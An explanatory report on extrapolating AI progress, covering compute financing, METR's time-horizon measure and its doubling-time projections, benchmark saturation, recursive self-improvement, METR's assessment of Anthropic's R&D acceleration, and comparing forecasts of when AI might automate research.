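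One reply is that revenue can pay for further growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Lenders also provided nearly $50 billion for its chips and data centres, much of it before revenue surged. Google and the chip designer Broadcom, which both profit from the project, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the chip debt that Broadcom backed, but wanted 8.5% on debt that it did not back and that would be repaid last. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, and that this spending was growing 4-fold a year.

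Network companies also borrowed against expected demand in the late 1990s, but capacity was then growing faster than traffic. AI computing was scarce in 2026, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites a rough estimate that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year and supply only 3-fold to 4-fold. This shortage makes a sudden glut less likely in the next year or two, but it is weak evidence about 2032, because revenue has a ceiling too. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 10-fold a year, as it did in 2025, it would pass world output before the end of 2029.

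Better algorithms are a stronger answer to Ord's figures. With efficiency growing 3-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year even if spending stayed level. A million-fold increase would then take nine years instead of 35. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when budgets stop growing. Today, growth in compute alone produces a million-fold increase in about nine years. A small drop in error can also make a large difference to a task with many steps.

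New chips could also help. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because the new chips were more powerful. But better chips are unlikely to replace rising budgets. If spending stayed level, price-performance would have to grow 5-fold a year to keep training compute growing at its present rate. The fastest rate Nordhaus fitted was 2.1-fold a year, for 1985 to 1995. At that pace, developers would still have to increase their spending 2.4-fold every year.

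## What happens when AI capability trends are extended ten years

AI ability has no standard unit, unlike compute, money and electricity, so researchers have to choose a scale before they can extend a trend in it. The choice has a large effect on the ten-year forecast. The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

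### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If nobody has a reliable time for a task, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate:

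p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

Two points are enough to draw the curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread of forum comments, gives METR's original time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These values put b at about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

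The curve averages over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

One of the main developers of the time horizon measure, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that people often mistake it for how long an AI model can work on its own, and that many readers overstate its precision. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't match a day's work by an employee who already knows the project.

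The results apply mainly to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

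| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 270-fold in three years, which is a doubling every four and a half months.

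The first four figures come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. This raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error that had made the horizons of recent models up to 25% too high. The January figures in the table predate this correction, but an error of that size equals only about five or six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

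The figure for Mythos Preview is less certain. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Adding longer tasks is expensive. To get an average time for a month-long task, METR would have to pay several professionals for about a month each.

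In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

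The smooth trend therefore comes from tasks whose results a computer can check, and these tasks are also the best suited to reinforcement learning. Extending the trend to all work requires assuming that progress on these tasks will carry over to work that a computer can't check.

### Ten more years of doubling

Published doubling times for the horizon range from about seven months to 89 days. The original paper's estimate was seven months for models since 2019. METR's January 2026 estimates were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026) and Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*, 2026) both gave about four months. The table projects a 16-hour horizon ten years ahead at each rate, counting 2,000 working hours as one person-year.

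| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17 | 1,200 person-years |
| 131 days | 28 | 2 million person-years |
| 4 months | 30 | 9 million person-years |
| 89 days | 41 | 18 billion person-years |

The values range from about 1,200 person-years, the work a firm of 120 people does in ten years, to enough work to keep everyone in the world's workforce busy for about five years. Even rounding "seven months" to 207 days instead of 213 raises the lowest value to 1,600 person-years.

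The spread of values in the table is more informative than any one of them. The highest value is about 15 million times the lowest, although all four growth rates describe the same few years of progress and differ mainly in which models they include. Choosing one of the rates means deciding how much weight to give the last two years, and the data can't show which weight is right.

Estimates of the doubling time have also changed quickly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. Replacing 135 days with 89 multiplies the ten-year result by about 16,000.

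The record of time horizons covers only seven yearly changes, so a ten-year forecast has very wide error bars. If yearly shocks are only as large as is typical for a technology improving as fast as transistors (a K of 0.4), Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% range from about 1/120 of the central forecast to about 120 times it. The true range is probably wider, because time horizons have grown more than twice as fast as transistor costs fell, and technologies that improve faster tend to do so more erratically.

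Some of the uncertainty comes from METR's measurements of how long people take to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Over ten years, the error in the doubling time matters more. At a four-month doubling time, a 2.3-fold error in today's horizon shifts the forecast by about five months, but a doubling time 10% longer makes the horizon forecast for ten years ahead almost seven times shorter. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled professionals for harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

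Equal ratios on METR's scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that starts with GPT-4's 3.5 minutes includes a range in which a small gain in ability produced a large gain in time horizon.

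The scale also has an upper limit. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, or 5,000 times as long as 16 hours. The horizon would reach that length after about seven years at the slowest rate in the table, four years at a four-month doubling time and three years at the fastest. No one person could complete a longer task, so nobody could time one. METR can't get around this by adding up small jobs, because it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task, which a thousand people could finish by working at the same time. It isn't clear what a single task of 9 million person-years would be.

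### Why test scores can't keep rising

Most measures of AI ability are test scores, which cannot rise above 100%. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not fully comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published after finding many errors.

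A straight line through these scores rises 6.6 percentage points a month and would pass 100% within two weeks. Exponential growth at the same pace would give a score of about 1,900% after another 14 months. An S-curve avoids impossible values, but it would only forecast that models will keep scoring near 100%. GPT-6 Astra soon solved the last problem that no AI model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between better models, even if their mathematical ability keeps improving.

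One solution is to combine many tests of different difficulty into a single scale, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. The index estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each test, and the expected score depends on the difference between them. Suppose a new model raises the score on an easy test from 90% to 99% and on a hard test from 10% to 50%. Both results suggest a similar improvement in ability, although the first gain is much smaller in percentage points, because the odds of a correct answer rise about tenfold on each test, from 9 to 99 on the easy one and from 1/9 to 1 on the hard one. When models reach the top of an old test, harder tests can extend the scale if some of the same models have taken both.

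GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two recent growth rates, 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's count and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's own version. If either rate held for ten more years, the score would rise from 167 to 307 at the first rate or 331 at the second.

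Nobody knows what a score of 307 points would mean in practice, because points have no fixed value in work done and no model has come near that score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success has come with a gain of about five points. By that rule, ten years at 14 points a year would bring 28 doublings, and ten years at 16.4 would bring almost 33. The second horizon would be nearly 30 times as long as the first, even though the two forecasts look close in points. The rule comes from models with 80% horizons of four hours or less, and may not hold far beyond that.

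A high score doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

### How AI research could speed up the trend

All these extrapolations assume a constant rate of progress. But AI models now do part of the work of AI research. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, each doubling should take less time than the one before. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

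Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all further doublings, however many there are, is

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The formula then gives an infinite horizon after little more than three years, so some limit would have to stop the process first. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, about 14.5 doublings fit into ten years, and a 16-hour horizon grows to about 190 person-years, compared with 9 million person-years if every doubling took the same time.

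The second case is plausible too. Easy improvements may run out, and limits on spending and electricity may leave too little computing power to test all the ideas AI produces. METR's original paper found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that accelerates towards infinity, but the expected feedback had hardly started by then.

Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Like test scores, these shares can't exceed 100%, so a share of 26% can double only once more. They also don't measure how much faster the work goes.

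#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, interviews and results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

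The main evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR ruled out faster growth in computing as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone had raised the pace of progress to

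1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times its earlier level.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence. Both figures could still be right. By the reasoning of Amdahl's law, if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

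Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. However, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this.

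The acceleration is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that results for public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos rather than a faster trend, and that results for unreleased models are needed to tell the two apart. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speedup. METR had data on Anthropic's computing that the economists lacked, but the evidence for METR's conclusion is redacted.

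#### Records of actual research work

Naam mainly objects that tests greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses published data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes real research tasks of different lengths. After allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, he calculates that the 80% time horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on test scores are 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

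A 33-fold gap between performance on tests and on real work matters less for a long forecast than its size suggests. It equals about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag behind the tests by less than two years. Slower growth on real work would matter much more, because the gap would keep widening.

OpenAI's data are less clear about growth than Naam suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with slow growth at an 80% success rate, because agents can improve a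 lot on long tasks while still failing short ones for other reasons, such as missing context.

Researchers choose which tasks to give to AI, though, and may have chosen differently as the models improved. Success also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run its models. OpenAI's researchers say most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came from people.

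AI can therefore speed up coding a lot while speeding up research only modestly. The case for runaway progress depends on AI taking over the other parts of research, such as choosing what to study, and models did poorly on similar tasks in METR's November tests.

### Current forecasts

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces all human researchers at an AI company | probably in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
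| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median year 2050 | it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | none |
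| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI | October 2032 | none |

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. It relies on trends more than the other forecasters do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) wrote that they no longer wanted to depend on METR's time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, and because people disagree about how much the trend will accelerate. The three preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, and also used revenue.

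Within three months, METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's previous forecast, the earliest in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

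Most of the simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extends the AI models' skill at choosing promising research, another the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, and a third the share of research that Claude leads. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated futures in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the forecast later. These methods are not independent, because several use data from the same company or METR's estimate of its pace. If that estimate is wrong, several of the forecasts will be wrong too.

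The group's earlier forecasts have been both too slow and too fast. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. If METR is right, all of the group's August forecasts were too slow. *AI 2027* predicted test scores that were too high at first. According to a comment in tdo's thread, it had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the actual score was 75%.

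Such a verdict can change quickly, as the scenario's forecast for time horizons shows. Another commenter read the forecast as four hours at 80% success for the end of 2025 and considered GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the scenario. By Naam's account, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months too early. Its later values look much worse if judged by real work. The scenario's fast version predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take months, which Naam estimates is more than 100 times too high.

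The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for their judgement instead of extending a trend. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reports a median arrival year for human-level AI of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that human-level AI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate of that chance is 80%, so their figures imply only about a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

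Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from definitions. A company could automate its own research long before AI outperforms most lawyers and accountants. But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, and different definitions can't explain a disagreement that large. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

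Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. About 1,800 users answered the first question in the table and about 1,900 answered the second. They may use trends, but they don't have to. Each question defines the AI it asks about by a list of tests. The list for general AI includes assembling a model car, so its date, the later of the two, depends partly on robots. None of the dates in the three groups' main forecasts has arrived yet.
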